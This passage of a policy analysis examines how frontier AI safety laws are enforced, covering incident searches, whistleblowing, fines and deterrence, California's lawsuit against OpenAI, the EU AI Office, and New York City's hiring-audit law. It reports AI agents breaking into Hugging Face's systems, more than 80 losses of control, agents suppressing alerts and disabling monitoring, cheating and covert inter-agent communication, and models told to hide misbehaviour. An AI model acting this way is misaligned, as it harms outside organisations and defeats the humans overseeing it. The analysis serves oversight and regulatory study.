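Anthropic's own searches had similar problems in practice. Its July search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts, in which the company found a fourth incident while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

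The two searches found three and four incidents, with three in common, so the formula gives a total of four, which suggests that none are missing. The scale of the second search is better evidence than the formula, because one company ran both searches, knew about all four incidents before the second began, and relied on its own AI model, Claude, to review transcripts each time. Any incidents that Claude tends to overlook could be absent from both lists. The total also excludes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic planned to assess that incident separately.

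California's emergency office is well placed to make such estimates because developers and the public send it reports through the same portal. It could match the two sets of reports confidentially and publish the size of the overlap without naming any company. This would work only if the legal definition were broad enough to produce more than a handful of reports.

### Employees who report breaches

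Employees may be the only people who know about a breach with no visible effects, such as Halden's backdated signature. They can report it to someone inside the company, to a regulator or to the press. Reporting internally is usually the quickest way to get a problem fixed, but it depends on the company's willingness to act.

AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes Anthropic's channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Employees and board members can report anonymously through an outside company's software, and research partners appear to be able to use it too. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the scaling policy, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. The whistleblowing policy prohibits retaliation and promises internal and external reviews of whether the company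 follows it. Other kinds of misconduct fall under separate policies, which Anthropic had not published as of December 2025.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing a covered employee for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the report is true. Breaking the company's own framework violates the act, so the protection covers reports of many safety protocol breaches. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whoever uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

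But a covered employee is someone whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains servers and happens to see agents exchanging messages might not qualify.

Employees have some reason to fear retaliation if they report breaches internally. AIWI, which campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator. In 2021, 75 per cent of the commission's successful whistleblowers had first reported internally. People who had first reported internally also accounted for 95 per cent of the retaliation cases the commission documented. The two figures describe different groups, so they don't show how likely retaliation is after an internal report. The second figure is probably high partly because employers can't retaliate over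 confidential outside reports they don't know about. Still, an employee worried about retaliation might reasonably go to the regulator first.

Little is known about how often AI employees use these channels. According to AIWI, Anthropic has informally shared some information about use of its system with METR, but as of December 2025 Anthropic had not committed to publishing such figures regularly. Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had not published their full policies by then. In its lawsuit, California accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, but no court has tested the allegation yet.

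AIWI recommends that companies track the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, and how often people suffer retaliation. A high share of anonymous reports can mean that staff don't trust the company to protect them. No reports could mean that there were no breaches, nobody knew the channel existed, or nobody dared to use it. A company could tell these apart by asking staff in an anonymous survey whether they had seen a breach and whether they had reported it.

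Outsiders know less than employees but risk less by reporting a breach. They include victims such as Hugging Face, testing partners, researchers who trace agents' activity on public websites, and watchdogs such as the Midas Project, which based its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex on OpenAI's own documents. Most outsiders can detect only breaches that leave a public trace.

### Why more reports can be good news

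The number of incidents a company reports is the number that happen, multiplied by the share it finds and by the share of found incidents it reports, so a change in any of the three changes the reported number.

Suppose a company has 100 incidents in one year, finds 20 per cent and reports half of those, for a total of ten reports. The next year it has 80 incidents, finds 60 per cent and reports 90 per cent of those, for a total of about 43. Reports have more than quadrupled although incidents have fallen by a fifth. Punishing the company for the increase would give it a reason to stop looking for incidents.

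Much of the rise in public reports during 2026 came from companies looking harder and disclosing more. Anthropic's fourth intrusion happened in January but became public in September, so a chart by publication date would place it in September. Charting incidents by the date they happened corrects this, but recent months will look better than they were until incidents discovered late are added.

A low count is just as ambiguous. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. She also noted that when the law passed, no frontier company had met its reporting thresholds. If the emergency office received no reports, that could therefore mean that every company was complying or that none was.

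A company can check whether conduct has become worse by running the same detector over old and new records and comparing the number of cases per record. OpenAI did something similar after the Hugging Face attack. It ran its latest monitors over logs from a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, and found that cheating and unauthorized communication between agents had increased during training. Better detection can't explain the increase, because the monitoring method was the same throughout.

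The same approach can reveal an improvement. According to Mediafax, OpenAI found instructions to hide mistakes or misbehaviour in 2.15 per cent of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 0.27 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. If the monitor caught the same share of cases in both models, the behaviour was about eight times rarer in GPT-6 Astra. An outsider would need to test that assumption by planting known examples in both sets of records and counting how many the monitor caught.

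## Legal powers, penalties and whether they deter

The consequences of a detected breach depend on who has authority over the company. In the European Union, the AI Office can demand documents, test a model and order the company to take it off the market. The American states that regulate frontier developers can mostly sue for money. Neither power does much for safety if a company expects to gain more than it loses by breaking a rule.

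### What each enforcer can demand, order and fine

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and its enforcement powers began to apply on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how they escalate. The office can first require a company to hand over technical documentation, summaries of training data and other compliance material. If that isn't enough, or if the office's panel of scientific advisers raises an alert about a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The company must then give access to the model, and to its source code if the office asks. Finally, the office can require the company to meet its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

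A company that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, or 15 million euros if that is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3 per cent would exceed 9 billion euros. The ceiling is lower than the 4 per cent in the EU's data protection law and the 6 per cent in its Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms. But the Commission imposes AI fines itself, whereas 27 national authorities enforce the data protection law, and critics say some of them are slow and inconsistent.

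California's SB 53 is much narrower. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty section, as Public.Law reproduces it, applies when a company fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report a critical safety incident, or fails to follow its own framework. The section provides only for a fine, so it doesn't empower the Attorney General to order a new test or the withdrawal of a model.

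Illinois allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and penalizes companies that fail to obtain the yearly audit, according to the National Law Review. From January 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file. The state's emergency agency can fine developers $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement, which comes to only $365,000 over a year. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced the same maximum penalties for first and later violations when she signed the RAISE Act in December 2025.

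The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, doesn't need an AI law to pursue any company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Those claims could include a public promise to test every model before release, if the company wasn't keeping it. But the FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to customers, which could be difficult because most of them have never read a safety framework. For a first deception, the FTC usually obtains an order to stop rather than a fine, though it can seek fines if the company breaks the order.

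### When breaking a rule pays

A company that thinks only about money will break a rule when:

G > p × F + L

Here G is what it gains from the breach, p is the detection probability, F is the fine and L is everything else it expects to lose. The formula assumes that every detected breach ends in a fine. If only half do, the expected fine is half of p × F.

Suppose Halden, the invented company from earlier sections, earns just over $500 million a year, which makes it one of the smallest companies that SB 53 requires to follow a framework. Finishing the biology tests would delay its next launch by a week. If the delay costs a week's revenue, skipping the tests saves Halden 500 ÷ 52, or about $9.6 million. With a 10 per cent chance of a $1 million fine, the expected fine is $0.1 million. If the fine were Halden's only possible loss, it would have to reach 9.6 ÷ 0.1, or $96 million, to cancel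 out the gain from skipping the tests.

Better detection alone can't close this gap, because a $1 million fine is less than 18 hours of Halden's revenue. Once all three state laws are in force, a first breach could bring fines of up to $3 million in total, and a repeat up to $7 million. Even if every state were certain to catch the breach and impose the maximum, Halden would still gain more than it paid in fines.

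European fines rise with a company's turnover. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, a 3 per cent fine is 600 million. A 10 per cent chance of paying it has an expected cost of 60 million, which is less than the 385 million the company takes in revenue each week. The table shows the same comparison for both companies, with a 10 per cent chance of detection, maximum fines, and dollars and euros treated as equal.

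| Yearly revenue | Gain from launching a week early | Expected fine, SB 53 | Expected fine, EU | Fine needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 9.6 million | 0.1 million | 1.5 million | 96 million |
| 20 billion | 385 million | 0.1 million | 60 million | 3.85 billion |

The company's size does not affect whether the European fine deters it, because the gain and the fine are both shares of turnover. A gain of one week's revenue is about 1.92 per cent of annual turnover, so a 3 per cent fine outweighs it only if the probability of detection is above 1.92 ÷ 3, or about 64 per cent.

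For most launches, a week's delay costs less than a full week's revenue, because the company can keep selling its older models while it finishes the tests, and many customers will buy the new one a week later. If the new model would raise revenue by 10 per cent, a week's delay costs the smaller company about $1 million and the larger one 38 million euros. At those costs, the expected European fine is large enough to deter both companies, but the expected Californian fine is still about a tenth of what would deter the smaller one. A delay could cost far more than a week's revenue, however, if a rival used the week to win customers who never came back.

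The fines in the table are also maximums. A court that must consider severity is unlikely to impose the full amount if the model passed its tests but they finished three days late. Companies may give less weight to a fine that arrives years after the launch.

### How many violations is one breach?

The maximum total fine under a "per violation" ceiling depends on how violations are counted. Halden launched before its tests finished and backdated a signature. A court could treat this as one violation of the framework, add another if Halden then published a false statement about its compliance, or count each of the three days on which customers used an untested model. Even the highest of these counts is far below the 96 maximum fines that Halden would have to expect, at a 10 per cent detection probability, before the breach became unprofitable.

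How violations are counted matters even more under California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, because the maximum penalty is only $2,500 per violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), California's Court of Appeal upheld $302 million in penalties under that law and the state's false advertising law over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set a penalty of $1,250 per violation and counted each misleading communication separately, reaching about 275,000 violations and nearly $344 million. The appeal court struck out the penalties for oral communications, which left about 240,000 violations. An AI company that repeats a false safety claim to many customers could therefore face a much larger total penalty than SB 53's higher maximum per violation would suggest.

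### Losses other than fines

Companies often obey rules that carry trivial fines, because a breach can have other expensive consequences. A court order is one of the most expensive. If a judge made Halden postpone a launch by four weeks, it would lose about $38 million, again assuming that a week's delay costs a week's revenue. A 10 per cent chance of such an order amounts to an expected loss of $3.8 million, which is 38 times the expected fine under SB 53.

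One incident can also bring in several enforcers at once. After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face in July 2026, Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI under its law against deceptive trade practices. According to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), a coalition of states had demanded that OpenAI stop all the tests that led to the hack until it could show that it could run them responsibly. The demand was not a court order, but ignoring it could look bad in a later lawsuit. Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the safety of ChatGPT, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Suing an executive personally can deter someone who would willingly let the company pay a fine.

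SB 53 doesn't let private groups sue, but they can sue under other laws. On 12 November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the Unfair Competition Law. The title of the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) indicates that they are seeking court orders, not damages. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want to halt further development. A court may well consider that too drastic, but even a small chance of a freeze would be a larger expected loss for the companies than any fine under SB 53.

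Customers may leave after a breach, and researchers who joined a company because of its safety promises may quit. These losses are hard to predict, but they are probably smaller when customers believe that every rival has the same problem.

Most of these losses occur only if the breach is discovered, so L also depends on the detection probability. Suppose exposure would cost Halden $50 million in lost customers and legal fees on top of the $1 million fine. At a 10 per cent detection probability, its expected loss is $5.1 million, still less than the $9.6 million it gains by skipping the tests. Raising the fine to $10 million increases the expected loss only to $6 million. Keeping the fine at $1 million and doubling the detection probability increases it to $10.2 million, which is more than the gain. For a company with a lot to lose from exposure, a legislature may therefore achieve more by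 paying for better audits than by raising fines.

None of these threats fully deters a company from risking a catastrophe, because it can't lose more than it has. If a company worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, it bears at most a tenth of the cost. Insurance might not cover the rest. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs quote Anthropic warning investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to underwrite the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. This is a reason to enforce safety rules before anything goes wrong, when the company owes less and can still pay.

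### California's case against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September 2026. At the end of that month, his office served OpenAI with a subpoena about cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

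One of the state's two claims is that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure, isolated environments. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, these assurances were misleading because the company broke its own internal policies and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain the models. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* adds that this claim also covers the agents' unauthorized access to other organisations' systems, including non-public data on Australian government websites.

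The other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that unsafe tests could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than the tests benefit society.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. The state says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to detail all the incidents it knew about. If that is accurate, it shows a weakness in relying on subpoenas. A company can delay for months while the Attorney General has only a rough idea of what to ask for, whereas the AI Office can fine a company for an incomplete answer.

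The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money or property it acquired through unfair competition, and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants each defendant to pay $2,500 for each violation. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group. If the court counted only the 80 losses of control that OpenAI has admitted to the state, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). If it counted every Californian who relied on a misleading statement about safety, they could reach hundreds of millions of dollars.

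OpenAI objects that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. It also says that since July it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened safeguards across its research systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

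The point about other companies answers the nuisance claim better than the deception claim. If no company can yet contain such models reliably, a court might find OpenAI's precautions reasonable by industry standards, but it could also conclude that the whole industry is running unsafe tests. A company that promised constant oversight and didn't provide it has misled people whether or not its rivals did the same. The later improvements could help OpenAI argue that a court order is unnecessary, but they don't change what it said or did before July.

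No court has ruled on any of the allegations. One pressure on the state is financial, since a court order that badly slowed OpenAI would probably reduce California's tax revenue. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, companies in California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus.

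### Why the state relied on older laws

SB 53 is California's law for frontier developers, yet the caption of the state's complaint cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, and the introduction does not mention SB 53. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, including breaches of other statutes. But the claims that Attorney General Rob Bonta emphasized don't depend on SB 53.

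The most likely reason is that SB 53 fits the incident poorly, since state officials had already concluded that the act didn't require anyone to report the attack on Hugging Face. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, considers the gap a mistake. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, before signing SB 53.

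Remedies probably mattered too. Under SB 53 the state could have sought up to $1 million per violation, 400 times the maximum under the Unfair Competition Law, but the act's penalty section does not provide for orders to change how OpenAI tests its models. Bonta's choice suggests that he wanted control over OpenAI's future conduct more than a fine. He also argued that no special law is necessary. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that Bonta said the rule against building or testing dangerous things without safeguards is the same for a car, a toy or an AI model.

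SB 53 may not cover the allegation that OpenAI broke its own policies. The act makes it illegal for a large developer to breach its published framework, but the rules that OpenAI allegedly broke may have been internal. Even if they were in the framework, the state would first have to win arguments about the framework's wording, like those over GPT-5.3-Codex. In a deception case, the state can instead rely on what an ordinary reader would have understood.

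The general laws also change what the court has to decide. Under SB 53, it would decide whether OpenAI complied with its framework. In the nuisance claim, it has to decide whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, which is harder for a judge with no technical background. Nuisance law also gives companies less warning of what is unlawful. Halden can read in its framework that launching before the tests finish is a breach, but nobody can look up how secure a test environment must be to avoid being a nuisance. If courts settle such questions only after an incident, careful companies may give up some harmless research, while reckless ones bet that they won't have an incident.

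### Dialogue or punishment

Regulators can also work with a company to fix a problem before they punish it. The AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the company about its tests and safeguards before demanding access to a model or ordering a corrective measure. If the company offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, under which companies often settle cases by agreeing to change their behaviour without a formal finding that they broke the law.

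Negotiating a binding commitment can be much faster than a lawsuit, and the commitment can work well as a checkable requirement if the office insists on a pass condition and a deadline. But nobody decides whether the company broke the rules, so other companies learn less about what the law requires. A company could also use the talks to delay. Christoph warns that if the first dialogues end in vague assurances, companies will conclude that the office doesn't want a confrontation.

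Companies that sign the Commission's code of practice can expect more trust and fewer requests for information than those that don't. This encourages companies to sign, but it also makes violations by signatories less likely to be detected. A careless company could therefore sign mainly to attract less attention. The Commission could guard against this by checking a few signatories at random.

The best argument for cooperation is that regulators depend on companies for information. In California's lawsuit, Bonta uses OpenAI's own admission of more than 80 losses of control against it. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also cites OpenAI's disclosure that its internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Rivals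 may decide it is safer not to count such incidents or publish such research. But the admission came out of an investigation, and OpenAI would have had less reason to make it to an official who had no power to sue.

Regulators can reduce this conflict by fining companies less for breaches they report themselves. A company that expects to be fined F with probability p if it stays silent will report only if the reduced fine is below p × F. With a 10 per cent detection probability and the $96 million fine that would deter Halden, the reduced fine has to be just under $9.6 million. That is about what Halden gained from the breach, so the discount barely weakens deterrence. Under SB 53's $1 million ceiling, the reduced fine would have to be below $100,000 at the same detection probability.

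Evidence from other industries partly supports both approaches. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Shimshack and Ward studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. One additional fine cut the rate of violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year, mainly because mills that had not been fined took the regulator more seriously. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. Frontier AI developers also watch one another closely, so fining one could have a similar effect on the rest. But mills had to measure and report their discharges regularly, which made violations far easier to detect than a skipped test at an AI company.

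*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial plants that were covered by the Clean Air Act and had voluntarily promised to police themselves. Plants were more likely to keep that promise if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record were less likely to keep it. Neither study assigned fines or inspections at random, so some of the differences may have other causes.

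These results suggest that AI regulators should inspect every company often, talk with those that have behaved well, and fine those that break a binding commitment or have a record of breaches. The Gujarat experiment is consistent with this approach, since the factories that faced the harshest penalties cut pollution most. A regulator that never issued fines would lose the effect that Shimshack and Ward found, but if it relied only on fines, it would miss much of what companies could tell it.

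Europe's experience with the Digital Services Act is less informative. The European Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the act's main duties taking effect for the largest platforms in August 2023, then against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph thinks platforms still took compliance more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings, but offers no measure of the change.

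### Promising less to avoid breaking promises

SB 53 and the Illinois law penalize companies for breaking their own frameworks but set few minimum standards for what companies must commit to in them. A company can therefore avoid a penalty by honoring a commitment or by leaving it out of its framework.

Current fines are too small to give companies much reason to withdraw promises. Suppose Halden estimates a 20 per cent chance of accidentally missing one of its promised tests in a given year. With a 10 per cent detection probability and a $1 million fine, leaving the promise in its framework adds 0.2 × 0.1 × $1 million, or $20,000, to its expected costs. A $96 million fine, which would deter Halden from skipping tests on purpose, would raise that to $1.92 million, and Halden could avoid all of it by deleting the sentence that contains the promise. Raising fines without setting minimum standards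 therefore makes promises more reliable but also makes companies less willing to offer them.

Lawsuits over deception have a similar effect, with more money at stake. California's first claim against OpenAI rests partly on public assurances about monitoring and secure test environments, so a company that had said nothing about either would have been harder to sue for deception. Plaintiffs can use warnings in court too. The advocacy groups that sued the five developers quote statements by Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about how dangerous AI could be. Lawyers may well advise executives to be less frank.

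Companies' behavior so far is consistent with this worry but doesn't prove it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped promises to pause development as legal deadlines approached in 2026. The threat of penalties may have contributed, but competition was also intensifying, and a promise to pause is the hardest kind to keep when competitors are pressing ahead. Anthropic had already lengthened the interval between its tests in October 2024, before any state could fine a company for breaching its own framework.

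Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing companies above and below SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million. Both groups face competition, but only the larger companies can be fined for breaching a framework. If the larger companies removed firm promises more often than the smaller ones after the law passed, the law is a more likely cause. The comparison would be rough, because few companies are near the threshold and large developers differ from small ones in many other ways.

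Some existing rules limit how far companies can cut back their promises. SB 53 requires a company's framework to cover ten topics, and the company must publish and justify any material change, so Halden couldn't delete its testing promise silently. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring companies to address systemic risks whatever they have promised. Similarly, a company can't escape California's nuisance claim by keeping quiet about its safeguards. A state could also write a few minimum duties into law, such as finishing a dated list of tests before release, and leave companies free to promise more. It could then set high fines for breaching the minimum and lower ones for breaking an additional promise, so that companies would risk little by making one.

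## Measuring how well regulators enforce

A penalty deters companies only if the regulator is likely to find breaches and act on them. Fines are the easiest part of this work to count, but regulators can impose none for very different reasons. One regulator might oversee companies that broke no rules. Another might miss all 50 breaches that companies committed because it wasn't looking. A third might find 40 of 50 breaches and have the companies fix them without a fine.

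A rise in fines is just as hard to interpret, because it could come from worse conduct, better detection or a stricter regulator. The number of fines leaves out undetected breaches, but it does show whether a regulator is willing to use its powers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes researchers and campaigners who told the European Commission that the credibility of its AI rules depends on using penalties where appropriate.

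### Five better measures

In the table, a duty means one company's obligation under one rule, so five companies with 20 obligations each have 100 duties between them.

| Measure | Formula | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection coverage | Duties inspected ÷ duties in force | A quick look counts as much as a month's work |
| Detection rate | Real breaches the regulator found ÷ all real breaches | Nobody knows the total number of breaches |
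| Time to action | Median days from a breach to the regulator's first formal step | Leaves out breaches on which the regulator never acts |
| Correction rate | Findings confirmed as fixed ÷ findings whose deadline has passed | A regulator can raise it by pursuing trivial breaches |
| Repeat rate | Companies that broke the same duty again ÷ companies re-inspected after a breach | Falls if the later inspections are weaker |

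Coverage and detection have to be interpreted together. If a regulator inspects 30 of 100 duties and recognises half the breaches it looks at, it will find 15 per cent of all breaches, assuming they are spread evenly across the duties. If it chooses the 30 duties well enough that they contain 60 per cent of the breaches, it will find 30 per cent. A regulator under pressure to raise its coverage could rush its inspections and find fewer breaches than before.

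Time to action can make a regulator look effective even if it ignores most of the breaches it knows about. Suppose it learns of ten breaches, acts on four of them after 30, 40, 50 and 60 days, and does nothing about the rest. Its median time to action is 45 days, but that leaves out the six breaches it ignored. The share of known breaches it acted on within 90 days, 40 per cent, is a fairer measure because it includes all ten.

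The correction rate depends most on what the regulator counts as a fix. Halden, the invented company that launched a model before its biology tests had finished, could respond to a finding by rewriting its release procedure. If the regulator accepted the new document, it would record a correction without knowing whether Halden's practice had changed. It could find out by waiting to check whether the next model's tests finished before its launch.

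### Estimating what a regulator missed

The detection rate is the most informative of the five and the hardest to calculate. One way to estimate it is to have a second team re-inspect cases that the regulator has already reviewed. The team should choose at random from all of these cases, including those the regulator found clean, and work without knowing the earlier results. The two teams then resolve their disagreements about which breaches were real.

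Suppose a regulator reviews 50 cases and finds six breaches. A second team reviews the same cases and finds 12, including five of the regulator's six, and everyone agrees that all the breaches are real. There are then at least 13 breaches (12 + 1), of which the regulator found six, or 46 per cent. The regulator's true detection rate may be lower, since both teams could have missed the same breach.

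The Gujarat researchers similarly used re-checks to test private auditors. Re-inspecting a regulator's work is rarer, but New York City's law on automated hiring tools provides an AI example.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 to employers that use software to make hiring or promotion decisions or to substantially assist with them. Employers must have an independent auditor test the software for racial and gender bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

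Few employers appeared to comply. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students and the researchers who organised the search found audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Eleven employers had published both.

These figures don't give a compliance rate, because each employer decides whether its software falls under the law. The rate could be anywhere from 5 per cent, if all of the other 373 employers used such software, to 100 per cent, if none did. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether one was due. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. At least some of the missing audits were probably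 breaches, though. Several audit firms told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit of software covered by the law and then declined to publish it.

The city made outside checks harder by not keeping a public register of audits. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that hundreds of hours of searching turned up 116 audits published up to November 2024. These appeared in 44 reports and covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500 list of the largest American companies. Some employers and auditors had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so later visitors could not see whether the employer had complied the year before.

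The city agency relied mainly on complaints, and by September 2024 it had received none, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Some complaints may not have reached the agency, so the lack of them doesn't show that applicants had nothing to complain about. When auditors from the State Comptroller's office called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the agency, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The hotline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer it was about.

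### The agency's detection rate

The Comptroller's audit, published in December 2025, covered the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The agency had reviewed 32 companies with published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, also reports 32 companies and 17 potential violations. The problems concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who conducted them, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results.

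The agency found about 6 per cent of the known potential problems. Neither account specifies whether the one it found was among the 17. If it was, the agency found 1 of 17 (5.9 per cent). If it wasn't, the agency found 1 of 18 (5.6 per cent).

That figure is rough. If only eight of the 17 turned out to be real breaches, including the one the agency found, the rate would rise to 12.5 per cent. If the Comptroller's auditors also missed some, it would fall. Because the numbers are small, finding one breach out of 17 is statistically compatible with a long-run detection rate anywhere from well under 1 per cent to about 29 per cent. Even at the top of that range, the agency would overlook most of the breaches in front of it.

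The figure also covers only companies that had published an audit. Employers that used the software without publishing one had committed a more basic breach, but they could not be among the 32. The agency's detection rate across all employers was therefore probably lower than 6 per cent.

Some of the causes look fixable. The agency had a workbook for investigations and could consult the city's technology office, but DLA Piper reports that it used neither when it reviewed the 32 companies. It has since agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why it receives so few complaints, to set up a process for finding breaches that doesn't depend on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors found. Unless it investigates them all, nobody will establish how many were real, so the 6 per cent will remain an estimate.

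The agency told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it would see little evidence even if non-compliance were widespread, because it recognises about one problem in 17. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) therefore warns employers not to treat limited enforcement as a sign of low risk.

### What the hiring law can tell us about frontier AI

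The New York law is a useful precedent because it resembles the newer laws on frontier AI. A company arranges its own audit, publishes a summary and makes many of the decisions about what the rules cover. Illinois will use much the same arrangement from 2028. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides in doubtful cases whether the company's framework covers a model, which gives OpenAI discretion similar to a New York employer's.

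Frontier developers are easier to supervise than New York employers in one respect, because a regulator already knows who most of the large ones are. New York has a vast number of employers and no list of those that use hiring software. California requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework, so a missing framework is strong evidence of a breach. Null compliance is still a problem for duties that depend on an event. A developer that files no incident report may have had no incident, or may have decided that an incident did not meet the definition.

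Other differences make frontier AI developers harder to re-inspect. The Comptroller's auditors could find many of the problems in published documents, but a team re-inspecting a frontier developer would need its test logs and perhaps its models. There would also be few cases to sample. If five developers committed a total of four breaches in a year and the regulator found two, nobody could tell from those numbers whether its true detection rate was closer to 20 or 80 per cent. Re-inspection would therefore be more useful for identifying missed breaches than for calculating a precise detection rate.

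The Comptroller's test calls are easier to copy. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU's AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. An outside body could send test reports through each of these and through California's incident portal, then count how many reached someone able to act. This would cost very little and require no access to developers.

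### The EU AI Office so far

For a year before its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss with developers how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission still regards these dialogues as the office's first tool and keeps its formal powers for cases where they aren't enough. There are no public figures on how many dialogues the office has held or what companies changed as a result.

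The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. The later date may be when the requests were announced, since the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, posted about them that weekend, according to the French news report *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (Boursorama, 2026).

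The office sent one group of requests to developers of some of the most advanced models, asking about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training content nor taken part in a dialogue. A missing summary is one of the easiest breaches to spot, so the large number of requests doesn't show that the office has checked many safety duties.

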